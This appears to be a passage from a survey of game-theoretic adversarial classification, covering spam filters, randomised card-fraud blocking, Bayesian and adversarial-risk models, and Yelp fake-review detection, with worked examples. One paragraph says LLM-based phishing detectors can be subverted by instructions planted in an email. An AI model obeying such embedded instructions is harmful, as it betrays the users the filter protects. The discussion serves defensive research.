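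Both papers gave every message the same weight for both players because no information about the real costs was available. The F-measure also doesn't reflect that honest mail matters more to a provider. A provider would want to know how much spam each filter catches at a very low false positive rate, which the win counts don't show.

### Tests from 2024 and 2025 on the same generation of mail

Newer game-theoretic filters mostly use different mathematics but are still trained and tested on old email. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) trained on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and tested on each later year separately. Their attacker chooses a probability distribution and draws new spam from it, rather than editing old messages. The researchers set the amount of new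 spam at between 5% and 25% of the spam in the training set.

Up to 2001, the resulting filter was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression. In every year from 2003 on, it beat the 2011 Stackelberg model with at least one of seven amounts of added spam. Taking the best of the seven overstates the method's performance, because a defender has to pick one amount in advance, though small amounts (5% or 7.5%) did best fairly consistently. The results also depended strongly on where the solver started.

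Benfield and colleagues score filters with $P_4$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for spam and for legitimate mail, because the F-measure can be high for a useless filter. If 80% of the mail is spam, a filter that blocks everything has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for spam, which gives it an F-measure of 0.89 but a $P_4$ of zero.

Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, apply a new solver to the 2011 game. They train filters on one of four old public email collections and test them on all four. The best game-trained filter had a higher average accuracy than the best ordinary filter whichever collection they trained on. For example, training on TREC 2006 gave 85.5% against 81.0%, and training on TREC 2007 gave 76.9% against 57.7%. Most of the gain comes from the game rather than the new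 solver, since the 2011 solver reached 85.1% when trained on TREC 2006 and produced the 76.9% for TREC 2007. The results were mixed when training and test mail came from the same collection.

In at least one case, the gap is large for a simple reason. An ordinary SVM trained on TREC 2007 had an accuracy of 16.6% on Ling-Spam, the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had used in 2004. Of its 2,893 messages, 481 (16.6%) are spam, so a filter that labels every message as spam would get the same score. A different threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without any model of an attacker.

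### Machine-written email

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now cheaply write deceptive email, such as phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which phishing emails from a language model worked as well on employees as those by communications professionals. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) assessed 17,916 spear-phishing emails, which target a particular person, from five language models on eight yes-or-no criteria. More than 98% of GPT-4's emails counted as persuasive, but the supposed sender was credible in only 78% of Claude's and 59% of Gemma's. These scores do not show whether a filter would have stopped the emails. Researchers generated the emails, so the sample also cannot show how much real spam is machine-written.

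When spammers can reword messages easily, $\rho_a$ is small, or $\gamma$ is small in the one-message game. With $\rho=1$, lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.01 cuts the Nash weight by more than half and raises the defender's cost to 0.96, almost what it would be with no filter. If language models make rewording nearly effortless, a defender should put less weight on wording and more on features that are still hard to change, such as the reputation of the sending server.

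An email's wording still carries some information. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that an earlier detector reached an F-measure of 0.91 on 333 machine-written spear-phishing emails, although its developers had trained it only on older phishing and harmless mail. The test was small, and the detector used language models to turn each email into features.

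Many recent experimental filters ask a language model to judge the email. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), three models detected phishing with over 90% accuracy, but attackers could exploit them by rewording messages, switching languages or planting instructions in an email for the model to follow. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) finds that the operator's own instructions also greatly affect performance, with failure rates above 97% in the worst configurations. The linear games' formulas for the attacker's best response do not apply to these filters, because they require each word to shift the score by a fixed amount, and a single sentence may reverse a language model's decision.

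Some of these newer filters are trained against an attacker. *MultiPhishGuard* (Xue, Spero and colleagues, 2025) combines several language-model agents into one phishing detector, while another agent writes variations of emails to expose its weaknesses. This resembles the alternating rounds of Dalvi and colleagues more than an equilibrium computation. A detector trained against one attacker's variations may still leave a different attacker something to gain.

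*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines an equilibrium between an attacker and the recipient of a message, neither of whom chooses a filter. The attacker moves first by choosing instructions for a language model, which writes the message, and the recipient then decides how to respond. The attacker need not know how the recipient thinks, but must work from the guess that best fits the recipient's actual behaviour. This relaxes the assumption of complete information, though the payoffs in the spear-phishing example are assumed, not measured.

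As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a Nash or Stackelberg filter on machine-written email. A first comparison could use generated collections such as the one in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025). Repeating the 2012 procedure would require dated real mail from before and after spammers began using language models, because generated messages cannot show how spammers adapt to filters over time.

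## Fraud detection: randomised classifiers and attackers of unknown type

The filters tested on spam were all fixed rules. A bank that screens card payments can often do better by deciding at random, because the stakes in fraud vary. An email provider loses about the same from any missed spam message, but a fraud of 500 costs a bank five times as much as a fraud of 100. The bank often loses what the fraudster gains, because it refunds the customer. Blocking an honest payment also costs the bank business, but the fraudster gains nothing from it. The bank also rarely knows the fraudster's costs, such as how cheaply stolen goods have to be resold.

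### Blocking large payments some of the time

Suppose a fraudster with a stolen card can try to take either 100 or 500, and gets nothing if the bank blocks the payment. Honest customers make payments of both sizes, so for every fraud attempt, blocking all large payments costs the bank 200 in lost business, and blocking all small ones costs 80. The table shows what each fixed rule costs the bank per attempt if the fraudster knows the rule.

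| The bank blocks | The fraudster tries to take | Loss to fraud | Lost honest business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Small payments only | 500 | 500 | 80 | 580 |
| Large payments only | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Everything | Either | 0 | 280 | 280 |

Blocking everything is the cheapest of these rules, but none of them is part of an equilibrium. If the bank lets large payments through, the fraudster tries to steal 500, and the bank would do better to block large payments and give up 200 of honest business. If it blocks only large payments, the fraudster tries to steal 100 instead, and the bank turns away large honest payments without stopping any fraud.

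If the bank blocks everything, the fraudster gets nothing from either sum and may choose either. Blocking large payments is worthwhile only if at least 40% of attempts are large, because 40% of 500 is 200. Blocking small ones is worthwhile only if at least 80% of attempts are small. Both conditions can't hold, because the shares add up to more than 100%, so the bank has a reason to relax the rule whatever the fraudster does.

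If the bank blocks each large payment with probability $q$ and lets all small ones through, the fraudster expects $500(1-q)$ from a large attempt and 100 from a small one. When $q$ is below 0.8, the fraudster prefers the large sum, and the bank's cost is $500(1-q)+200q=500-300q$, which falls as $q$ rises. Above 0.8, the fraudster prefers the small sum, and the cost is $100+200q$, which rises with $q$. The best probability is therefore 0.8, and the cost is 260.

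At $q=0.8$ the fraudster is indifferent between the two sums, but the bank's strategy is a best response only if the fraudster tries for the large sum with probability 0.4. Blocking large payments then saves exactly the 200 it costs, so the bank is indifferent to blocking them. Blocking small payments would save $0.6\times100=60$ and cost 80, so the bank does not block them. The two strategies therefore form a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

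Knowing the probability 0.8 doesn't help the fraudster, but knowing the result of each draw would. If the bank drew once every morning and the fraudster could find out the result, the fraudster would take 500 on the unprotected days and 100 on the others. The bank's average cost would then be $0.2\times500+0.8\times300=340$, more than the cost of blocking everything.

The example also allows only one payment per stolen card. A fraudster who can make five payments of 100 steals 500 without the bank checking any of them. To prevent this, the bank would have to apply its rule to each card's daily total.

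### Ranking behaviour by what an attacker would gain

With two amounts, the bank has only four fixed rules to mix, but a real detector has far more. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lets the defender choose any classifier, whereas Brückner and colleagues fixed the form of the filter and let the defender choose only its weights.

In this game, a user is an attacker with probability $p$ and otherwise honest. Honest users' behaviour follows a known distribution $P_N$. An attacker chooses a behaviour $v$ and receives the reward $R(v)$ even if the defender detects it. A detected attacker also loses $c_d$, which represents the income it would have earned later. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses, and loses $c_{fa}$ for each honest user it flags.

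With $N$ possible behaviours there are $2^N$ classifiers. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only threshold classifiers, which flag every behaviour whose reward reaches some level. There are only $N+1$ of these, so with ten behaviours the defender has to consider 11 classifiers instead of 1,024.

The proof uses the fact that both payoffs depend only on the probability that the defender flags each behaviour. The defender has no reason to flag honest-looking behaviour that no attacker uses, because that would only cause false alarms. Attackers use several behaviours only if all of them give the same expected payoff after accounting for the risk of detection, so a more rewarding behaviour must carry a higher risk. A randomly drawn threshold can produce any pattern in which the risk never falls as the reward rises.

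The two players' indifference also fixes the probabilities. Sort the rewards as $r_1<r_2<\dots$ and let $\beta_i$ be the probability that the defender sets its threshold at $r_i$. Moving up from $r_{i-1}$ to $r_i$ earns the attacker $r_i-r_{i-1}$ more and raises the risk of detection by $\beta_i$. For the two to balance,

$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

The defender must be indifferent about flagging a behaviour that it flags only some of the time. This determines how often attackers use it:

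$$\alpha_i=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i).$$

Attackers therefore copy the distribution of honest behaviour, but only over the most rewarding part of the range. At the two ends of that part, the probability can be whatever is left over instead of the value the formulas give.

Dritsoula and colleagues consider the model suitable for malicious phone apps, among other cases, because an app has usually done some harm before the store removes it. Suppose a store has 100 honest apps for each malicious one. An attacker loses 50 when the store removes its app, and the store loses 1 when it removes an honest app. An app can behave in three ways, which earn an attacker 10, 20 or 40.

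| Attacker's reward | Share of honest apps | Probability of removal | Share of malicious apps | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0 | 40% | 10 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.2 | 40% | 10 |
| 40 | 10% | 0.6 | 20% | 10 |

The store removes nothing with probability 0.4, only the most rewarding group of apps with probability 0.4, and the two most rewarding groups with probability 0.2. Malicious apps split 2-to-1 between these two groups, just as honest apps do.

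Logistic regression ranks behaviour by how typical it was of past attackers. The equilibrium classifier ranks it by how much an attacker would gain, so the defender needs to know the attacker's reward function but doesn't need examples of past attacks. This helps when attackers change their methods but keep their goals. The ranking will be wrong, however, if the defender has the wrong reward function.

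The equilibrium also simplifies the attacker's problem, because behaviours with the same reward carry the same risk. For example, an intruder who can attack one of three targets, or none, at each of ten moments has 1,048,576 possible sequences. If only the number of attacks on each target matters, there are only 286 cases to consider.

Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not fit some cases. It assumes that the attacker always keeps its reward, but a spammer earns nothing from a message that the filter blocks. The model also does not fit the payment example, because a blocked payment earns the fraudster nothing. Its fixed detection cost does not suit tax fraud, where fines usually depend on the amount.

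### Fraudsters of several types

A bank faces many fraudsters, who differ in what they can do with a stolen card. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends the model of Dritsoula and colleagues to a Bayesian game, in which each player may have private information, called its type, and the others know only how likely each type is. An attacker of type $i$ gains $U_i^u(v)$ from input $v$ if the defender misses it and loses $U_i^d(v)$ if the defender detects it. Both amounts and the cost of a false alarm may vary freely with $v$.

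Suppose the defender wants to hold the expected gain of type $i$ to at most $G_i$. If it detects input $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, the attacker expects $U_i^u(v)-\pi(v)\,[U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v)]$. The smallest detection probability that keeps every type within its limit is

$$\pi_G(v)=\max\Big\{0,\;\max_i\frac{U_i^u(v)-G_i}{U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v)}\Big\}.$$

For the payment fraudster, the gain is the amount $A$ and the loss from detection is zero, so the formula becomes $\max(0,\,1-G/A)$. A limit of 100 means blocking payments of 500 with probability 0.8 and letting payments of 100 through. The bank's total cost per fraud attempt is

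$$G+200\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{G}{500}\Big)+80\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{G}{100}\Big).$$

This falls from 280 at $G=0$ to 260 at $G=100$, then rises to 500 at $G=500$. No other mixture, including one that sometimes blocks small payments, brings the guaranteed cost below 260. To carry out the strategy, the bank draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and blocks the payment if $\pi_G(v)\ge t$.

Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the bank's strategy in any equilibrium of their game is a minimax strategy. False alarms make the game general-sum, since they cost the bank money that no fraudster receives. But their cost depends only on the bank's rule and the honest customers, so adding it to the fraudster's payoff does not change what the fraudster does. The resulting game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria.

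The bank therefore pays at most 260 on average, whatever the fraudster does, even if the fraudster knows the probabilities in advance. Every equilibrium strategy gives the same protection, so the bank, unlike a defender with a fixed filter, does not need a theorem that guarantees a unique equilibrium. Minimax play suits card fraud better than spam because a card fraudster's profit equals the bank's loss.

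This argument holds only if the fraudster's gain is a constant proportion of the bank's loss. A fraudster who keeps 60% of every sum has the same preferences as one who keeps it all. But if expensive goods are hard to resell, the fraudster might keep all of a small sum and only half of a large one, while the bank still loses the full amount. The fraudster is then indifferent between small and large sums when the bank blocks 60% of large payments. If the bank publicly commits to blocking slightly more than 60%, the fraudster prefers small sums and the bank's cost is about 220. The cost is still 260 under the minimax rule and in the Nash equilibrium, where 40% of attempts are large.

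The bank's best policy can also change when there are several types of fraudster. Suppose some fraudsters can use only small sums and the others can use either. Blocking 80% of large payments still costs the bank 260 per attempt. If only 30% of fraudsters can use large sums, blocking nothing costs $0.3\times500+0.7\times100=220$, so the bank should let everything through. The break-even share is 40%. Below it, the fraudsters who can use large sums take 500 each, because the presence of the others makes blocking unprofitable for the bank. Roussillon and Loiseau saw a similar effect in a simulated game between a defender and two types of attacker with opposite interests. One type did better when the defender was equally likely to face either type than when it was the only type.

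### Computing the limits from a sample

A record with 19 yes/no features can take 524,288 forms, and the linear program for the exact equilibrium has a variable for each form. Roussillon and Loiseau search only for the limits $G_i$, one per type. They replace the averages in the defender's objective with averages over a labelled sample, then solve a linear program whose size depends on the sample, not on the number of possible inputs. The general hardness result for a leader facing several types does not apply here, because every type's gain is the defender's loss.

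The defender needs no separate estimate of how common fraud is or what honest payments look like, since the sample supplies both. As the sample grows, the probability of finding an exactly optimal strategy approaches one exponentially fast. The theorem does not give the exponential rate, and convergence can be very slow in some games. The defender must also know what each type of attacker would gain from every record in the sample.

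A bank without past data can adjust the limits as it goes. After each fraud by type $i$, it lowers $G_i$ by a small step, and after an honest payment that it had some chance of blocking, it raises the limits. Its average loss per payment exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of payments, and this bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Roussillon and Loiseau assume that the defender learns after each decision whether it faced an attacker and of which type, but a bank that blocks a payment may never find out.

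### Tests on card payments

Roussillon and Loiseau built one of their games from a public data set of 284,807 card payments that Europeans made in September 2013. Fraud makes up 0.172% of them, and the average payment is 88.35 euros. They used only the amount of each payment and assumed a single type of fraudster, who gains the amount $A$ if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of the amount.

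The trained strategy flagged payments of 700 euros with a probability of about 0.9 when $\ell$ was 0.006 and about 0.1 when $\ell$ was 0.074. Under the rule $1-G/A$, these probabilities correspond to limits $G$ of roughly 70 and 630 euros, and payments below the limit always go through.

These payoffs also give a simple formula for the best limit. The expected cost of false alarms on an honest payment above the limit is $\ell A(1-G/A)=\ell(A-G)$. Raising $G$ by one euro therefore saves $\ell$ on every honest payment above the limit and costs one euro on every fraud. With $p_a$ for the share of payments that are fraudulent, the two balance when

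$$P(A>G)=\frac{p_a}{(1-p_a)\,\ell}.$$

About 29% of honest payments exceed the limit when $\ell=0.006$, and 2.3% exceed it when $\ell=0.074$. If $\ell$ is below about 0.0017, the formula gives more than 100%, and the bank blocks everything. Above the limit, the fraudster's amounts have the same distribution as honest ones.

Under the model's solution, a bank would refuse nine out of ten payments of 700 euros and soon lose its customers. The refusal rate is this high because the classifier uses only the amount, although the data set has 28 further features of each payment, and because the fraudster in the model can choose any amount freely. Roussillon and Loiseau present the game as an illustration, not a system ready for use.

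Most of the test is simulated, because the researchers replaced the real frauds with an attacker who plays the game as the model assumes. Only the honest amounts, their number and the rate of fraud come from the data. The results show what the equilibrium looks like at realistic amounts, but not whether it would have stopped the fraudsters of 2013 or how they would have reacted.

The other tests measure how well the training method approximates the exact solution. In an artificial version of the bank game with 25,692 possible amounts, training on samples of 5,000 payments brought the average cost close to the optimum, although most samples did not yield the exact best limit. With samples as large as the card data set, the method always found the best limit.

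A harder test used random payoffs, four types of attacker and 19 yes/no features. A sample of 100 records gave results that were nearly optimal, but never exactly so. The payoffs all lay between 10 and 20, which probably makes it easier to get close to the optimum than in a bank, where one fraud can cost a hundred times as much as another.

### Randomising the weights of a filter

A defender can also randomise the kind of filter that Brückner and colleagues studied. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) let each player choose a probability distribution. The defender's filter weights and the attacker's altered inputs are then drawn at random from these distributions. In their main version, which uses a support vector machine, each weight and each altered feature follows a bell curve whose mean and spread the players choose.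 Randomising the filter is meant to make an attacker who doesn't know the exact filter change its inputs more to be equally sure of getting past it.

Each player minimises its expected cost. An equilibrium exists by a theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan if three conditions hold:

- The sets of permitted means and spreads are non-empty, closed, bounded and convex.
- The expected costs are continuous.
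- Each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in its own choices, which means that the choices costing less than any given amount form a convex set.

For uniqueness, Rota Bulò and colleagues apply Rosen's condition, as the theorem for fixed filters does, but to the means and spreads instead of the weights and inputs. It is enough that

$$(\rho_d\lambda_d+\kappa_d)(\rho_a\lambda_a+\kappa_a)>\tau,$$

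where $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature of a player's expected regulariser, $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature of its expected loss, and $\tau$ measures how strongly each player's slopes depend on the other's choices.

Their support vector machine does not satisfy the condition because its regulariser leaves out the constant term in the score, and so has no curvature in that direction. Removing the constant or adding a small penalty on it would satisfy the condition if $\rho_d$ and $\rho_a$ were also large enough. Rota Bulò and colleagues decided against this, arguing that stronger regularisers would either weaken the filter or make the simulated attacker too timid, and that the filter works well without a guarantee of uniqueness.

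In this game, however, neither player has a reason to randomise. Each player's cost is convex in its own action, so random variation around the mean raises both the expected loss and the regulariser. Rota Bulò and colleagues derive formulas for the slopes, which confirm that each player's expected cost increases with its own spread, so in equilibrium both players choose the smallest spread the rules allow. This argument doesn't apply to a bank that can only block a payment or let it through, because the bank can get something between the two only by randomising.

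The experiments require a variance of at least 0.000001 for each weight and 0.001 for each altered feature. The noise the attacker must add makes the score more variable when the weights are large, so it works much like an extra regulariser on the filter. Any advantage of the randomised filter over a fixed Nash filter probably comes from this regularisation, not from unpredictability.

### Tests against attacks outside the model

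Rota Bulò and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker does not play its equilibrium strategy. Their test attacker knows the filter perfectly and moves each malicious input in the most damaging direction, up to a maximum distance that they increased step by step. For each distance, they measured the share of attacks that each filter detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of honest inputs, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

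| Task | Data | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Telling 1 from 3 | Images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels | Randomised filter about as good as the fixed Nash filter |
| Telling 6 from 7 | The same | Randomised filter about as good as the worst-case filter, and the fixed Nash filter weaker |
| Spam | TREC 2007 emails, 1,000 words | Only the randomised and worst-case filters more robust than an ordinary one |
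| Malware in PDF files | 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, 114 keywords | The randomised and worst-case filters clearly more robust |

In the malware test, the attacker could only add keywords, because deleting parts of a malicious file might stop it from working. The two robust filters detected slightly less malware than the others when nobody attacked.

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one on later mail, where the Nash filters beat the worst-case filter. This could be because Rota Bulò and colleagues simulated a worst-case attack, which is what a worst-case filter is designed for.

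The test attack was also more familiar to the filters than it seems. The researchers trained the filters on a different attack, but chose each filter's settings by running the same kind of attack as in the test on separate validation data and keeping the settings that held up best. A defender cannot tune a filter this way against an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

### Beliefs about the attacker's costs

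All these games require the defender to know something about the attacker's payoffs. A Bayesian game replaces exact knowledge of those payoffs with a probability distribution over them. Rota Bulò and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Großhans, Sawade, Brückner and Scheffer, *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, with the first attempt to apply this approach to prediction games. The paper treats the parameters of either player's objective as uncertain, in problems where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

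The one-message game can serve as an example, since its defender wants a score close to a particular number. Let $\rho=1$, and suppose the price of changing the message, $\gamma$, is either 1 or 0.01 with equal probability. The attacker knows which, and the defender doesn't. Each type responds with $x'=\gamma/(\gamma+w^2)$, and the defender's best weight against the mixture is

$$w=\frac{E[x']}{E[x'^2]+1},$$

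where $E$ denotes the average over the two types. The solution is $w\approx0.346$. A defender who simply used the average price, 0.505, would choose 0.469. If both types respond to the weight in use, the defender's average cost is 0.832 with the Bayesian weight and 0.889 with the other. Averaging the prices hides the cheap attacker, who pushes the feature almost to zero.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and co-authors think that this still assumes too much. A Bayesian game usually requires a common prior, which means that both players know the same probabilities for the types and each knows that the other knows them. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this as unrealistic in security as full knowledge of the costs. In their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, only the defender's own beliefs matter. If the attacker sees the defence before acting, the method works as follows:

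1. Describe the attacker's decision as the defender understands it, with probability distributions for whatever the defender does not know about the attacker's goals and beliefs.
2. For each possible defence, draw values from these distributions many times and compute the attacker's best attack each time. This gives the probability of each attack.
3. Choose the defence with the lowest expected cost.

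The result need not be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the bank believes that fraudsters keep all of a small sum but only part of a large one, with that part equally likely to be anything from 20% to 100%. The bank then does best to block 76% of large payments, at an expected cost of 256, compared with 260 for the minimax rule. If the belief is wrong and every fraudster keeps everything, they all try for the large sum and the bank's expected cost rises to 272.

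The argument for the minimax rule is that it costs the bank at most 260, whatever the fraudster's share. By using it, the bank gives up an expected saving of 4 to avoid a possible extra loss of 12. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the bank trusts its beliefs. If it knew that fraudsters keep exactly half of a large sum, the saving would be about 40, so the bank has good reason to investigate how stolen goods are resold.

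When neither player sees the other's move, the defender also needs a belief about what the attacker expects. To form one, the defender must model how the attacker models the defender's reasoning, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop when the defender has no more information to use and assume a deliberately vague distribution at that point.

Where the defender stops reasoning matters in some cases but not in others. In the one-message game with two possible prices, a defender who thinks the attacker expects an ordinary filter, with a weight of 0.5, chooses a weight of 0.317. If the attacker expects 0.317, the best weight is 0.352, and one more step gives 0.345, almost the equilibrium value. But if both players know that the price is 0.01, each further step switches between a low weight and a high one, as retraining did at that price. Two defenders with the same beliefs about the attacker's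 costs could then choose very different weights because one reasoned a step further. An equilibrium avoids this by requiring the players' expectations to be correct, but adversarial risk analysis has no such requirement.

Adversarial risk analysis also needs more computation than the gradient solver of Naveiro and Ríos Insua. The solver simulates one attacker for each candidate defence, while adversarial risk analysis has to simulate many, with payoffs drawn from the defender's beliefs.

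### Objections to random decisions

A randomised classifier can, by chance, accept one honest customer's payment of 500 and refuse another's, even though both faced the same probability of refusal. The cheapest fixed rule in the example treats them alike only by refusing both, along with everybody who makes a small payment. A customer who asks why the bank refused a payment may not accept a random number as a reason, and an employee who wants to favour or harass someone could use chance as an excuse. A bank can guard against such abuse by recording the probability and the draw for every decision.

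Retries cause a more practical problem. If the bank makes a new draw each time, a fraudster who tries a large payment three times succeeds with probability $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. To bring the fraudster's expected gain back to 100, the bank would have to block about 93% of large attempts. If honest customers give up after one refusal, blocking that many costs the bank about 286, more than blocking everything. The bank could solve the problem by making one draw per card and keeping the result for the rest of the day, as long as the fraudster cannot test the card with a harmless payment of the same size first.

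A bank may not need to randomise if it can make false alarms less costly. Suppose it asks customers to confirm a payment by phone instead of refusing it, and that this always stops a fraudster. Suppose also that these checks lose a quarter as much honest business as refusals do, 50 for large payments and 20 for small ones. Checking every payment is then worthwhile if at least 10% of fraud attempts are large and at least 20% are small. Both conditions can hold at once, so the fixed rule of always checking is part of an equilibrium, and it costs the bank 70 per attempt.

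## Fake-review detection: mixing detectors against mixed attacks

The damage from a fake review depends on who posted it and on the genuine reviews the product already has, so a review site doesn't have a known loss for each one, as a bank does for a fraudulent payment. The attacker in this game therefore tries to influence sales, and the number of fake reviews that go undetected is a poor measure of success.

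### Who plays, and for what

Some sellers pay for five-star reviews to increase their sales. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied this trade on Amazon. They collected data by hand from large private groups, on Facebook and elsewhere, where sellers buy reviews, and then tracked the same products' ratings and sales ranks. They found that sellers bought fake reviews for a wide array of products. Shoppers rely on ratings, and platforms such as Amazon use them to rank products in search results, as the same researchers note in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work* (2021). A fake review can therefore help a seller reach shoppers who never read it.

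The attacker can choose a review's text, its rating, when it appears, which account posts it and which other products that account reviews. The account matters a great deal on Yelp, which gives "elite" status to people who often post good reviews. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, built a game around this fact. Their system, Nash-Detect, measures the attacker's success with a formula from earlier research on Yelp, which estimates a business's revenue as

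$$f = 1 + 0.035\,(\bar r-\bar r_{\text{site}}) + 0.036\,\bar e .$$

Here $\bar r$ is the business's average rating, $\bar e$ is its average rating from elite reviewers, and $\bar r_{\text{site}}$ is the average rating across the site. The "practical effect" of an attack is the rise in $f$ caused by the fake reviews the platform fails to remove.

Suppose a restaurant has 100 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, and five of them come from elite accounts and also average 3.5. Fifteen five-star reviews from new accounts raise $f$ by about 0.007, or 0.7% of baseline revenue. Fifteen from elite accounts raise it by about 0.047, or 4.7% of baseline revenue, because the elite average rises from 3.5 to 4.6.

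Suppose the spammer posts fifteen reviews from new accounts and one from an elite account. A detector that catches all fifteen but misses the elite review has a recall of 94% and leaves the spammer with 0.95%. A detector that catches only the elite review has a recall of 6% and leaves the spammer with 0.7%. A platform that counts the fake reviews it has removed would prefer the first detector, even though the second leaves the spammer with less.

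### Five attacks and five detectors

The spammer in Nash-Detect chooses from five predefined strategies, whereas the attacker in the spam game could change every feature of every message by any amount. The strategies differ in the accounts they use. Four use elite accounts. One of these picks the accounts at random, and the other three each pick those that a particular kind of detector would rate least suspicious. The fifth uses new accounts that post one review each. The strategies don't involve review text, and in the main experiments every fake review gives five stars and appears on the same day.

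A spammer could carry out every attack on a finite list, whereas the email model also allowed impossible changes, such as adding 0.4 of a word. But the detector is trained only against the listed strategies and mixtures of them, and a spammer may think of another.

The platform has five existing detectors:

- Prior scores accounts by suspicious behaviour.
- SpEagle and GANG spread suspicion along the links between accounts and products.
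- fBox looks for small groups of suspicious links.
- Fraudar looks for dense blocks, which are groups of accounts that review many of the same products.

Nash-Detect leaves these detectors as they are and learns only a weight $q_l$ for each. If detector $l$ gives review $r$ the score $d_l(r)$, the platform estimates the probability that the review is fake as $\sigma\big(\sum_l q_l d_l(r)\big)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

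The links between accounts and products make the attacker's problem harder than in email. With a squared-distance penalty, an email attacker could optimise each message separately. But when a review spammer uses an account for a second product, the new link can make the account's earlier reviews look suspicious too. There is no formula for the best attack. The practical effect also changes in jumps as reviews enter or leave the group the platform removes, so the gradient methods used for spam filters cannot minimise it directly.

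### How Nash-Detect trains the two players

Dou and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which each player tries something, observes the result and does more of what worked. Both players begin with equal weights on their five options. Each round, or episode, then has five steps:

1. For each target product, the spammer draws a strategy, mostly according to its current probabilities $p$, and posts fake reviews.
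2. The platform ranks all reviews by its combined score and removes the most suspicious 1%.
3. The algorithm calculates the practical effect on each target.
4. The spammer shifts probability towards strategies whose targets gained more than the average target.
5. The platform divides each target's gain among the fake reviews it missed, and charges the elite part of the gain only to elite reviews. It then adjusts $q$ so that the most costly misses get higher scores.

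In the last step, the platform minimises

$$\frac1M\sum_{r\ \text{missed}} -C(r)\,\log P(r\text{ is fake}),$$

where $M$ is the number of missed fake reviews and $C(r)$ is the share of the gain charged to review $r$. Ordinary training would set every $C(r)$ to the same value.

The game that this procedure is meant to solve is

$$\min_q\max_p\sum_{v}\max\{0,\ \text{practical effect on target } v\}.$$

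The game is zero-sum because the platform's payoff includes no penalty for false alarms. Dou and colleagues assume that human inspectors check the 1% carefully and delete no genuine reviews. The platform still has a reason to avoid false alarms, since every genuine review in the 1% takes the place of a fake one.

### Tests on Yelp reviews

The tests use three collections of Yelp reviews. Dou and colleagues removed the accounts already labelled as spammers, then added simulated attacks, which always place 15 fake reviews on each target.

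| Collection | Accounts | Products | Reviews | Elite accounts under the spammer's control | Targets | Fake reviews | Reviews in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 38,063 | 201 | 67,395 | 100 | 30 | 450 | about 680 |
| YelpNYC | 160,225 | 923 | 359,052 | 400 | 120 | 1,800 | about 3,600 |
| YelpZip | 260,277 | 5,044 | 608,598 | 700 | 600 | 9,000 | about 6,200 |

On YelpZip, even a perfect detector would have to leave nearly a third of the fake reviews in place. The simulated spammer is also powerful. Dou and colleagues did not have access to Yelp's own list of elite members, so they counted every account with more than ten reviews as elite. By that definition, 1.4% of the accounts in YelpChi are elite, and the spammer controls almost a fifth of those elite accounts.

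The next table gives the total practical effect on the 30 YelpChi targets when the platform uses a single detector.

| Attack | GANG | SpEagle | fBox | Fraudar | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite accounts, avoiding detectors that use links and behaviour | 4.89 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 1.42 | 4.91 |
| Elite accounts, avoiding dense blocks | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Elite accounts, avoiding behavioural rules | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.07 | 4.91 |
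| Elite accounts at random | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| New accounts | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The new accounts achieve about a ninth as much as the elite accounts. Fraudar is the only detector that stops much of any elite attack, and it fails against two of the four attacks.

These totals are suspiciously large. An effect of 4.9 on 30 targets is 0.163 per target, but a business whose overall and elite averages both rose from three stars to five would gain only 0.142. Many targets probably had no elite reviews already, and the calculation seems to have counted their missing elite average as zero stars. One surviving five-star elite review would then lift that average from zero to five, and more would not raise it further. This would also explain why, for most detectors, the practical effect hardly fell as recall rose from 0 to 80%. Recall is a poor guide to influence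 in any case, but it may be a better one for businesses that already have elite reviews.

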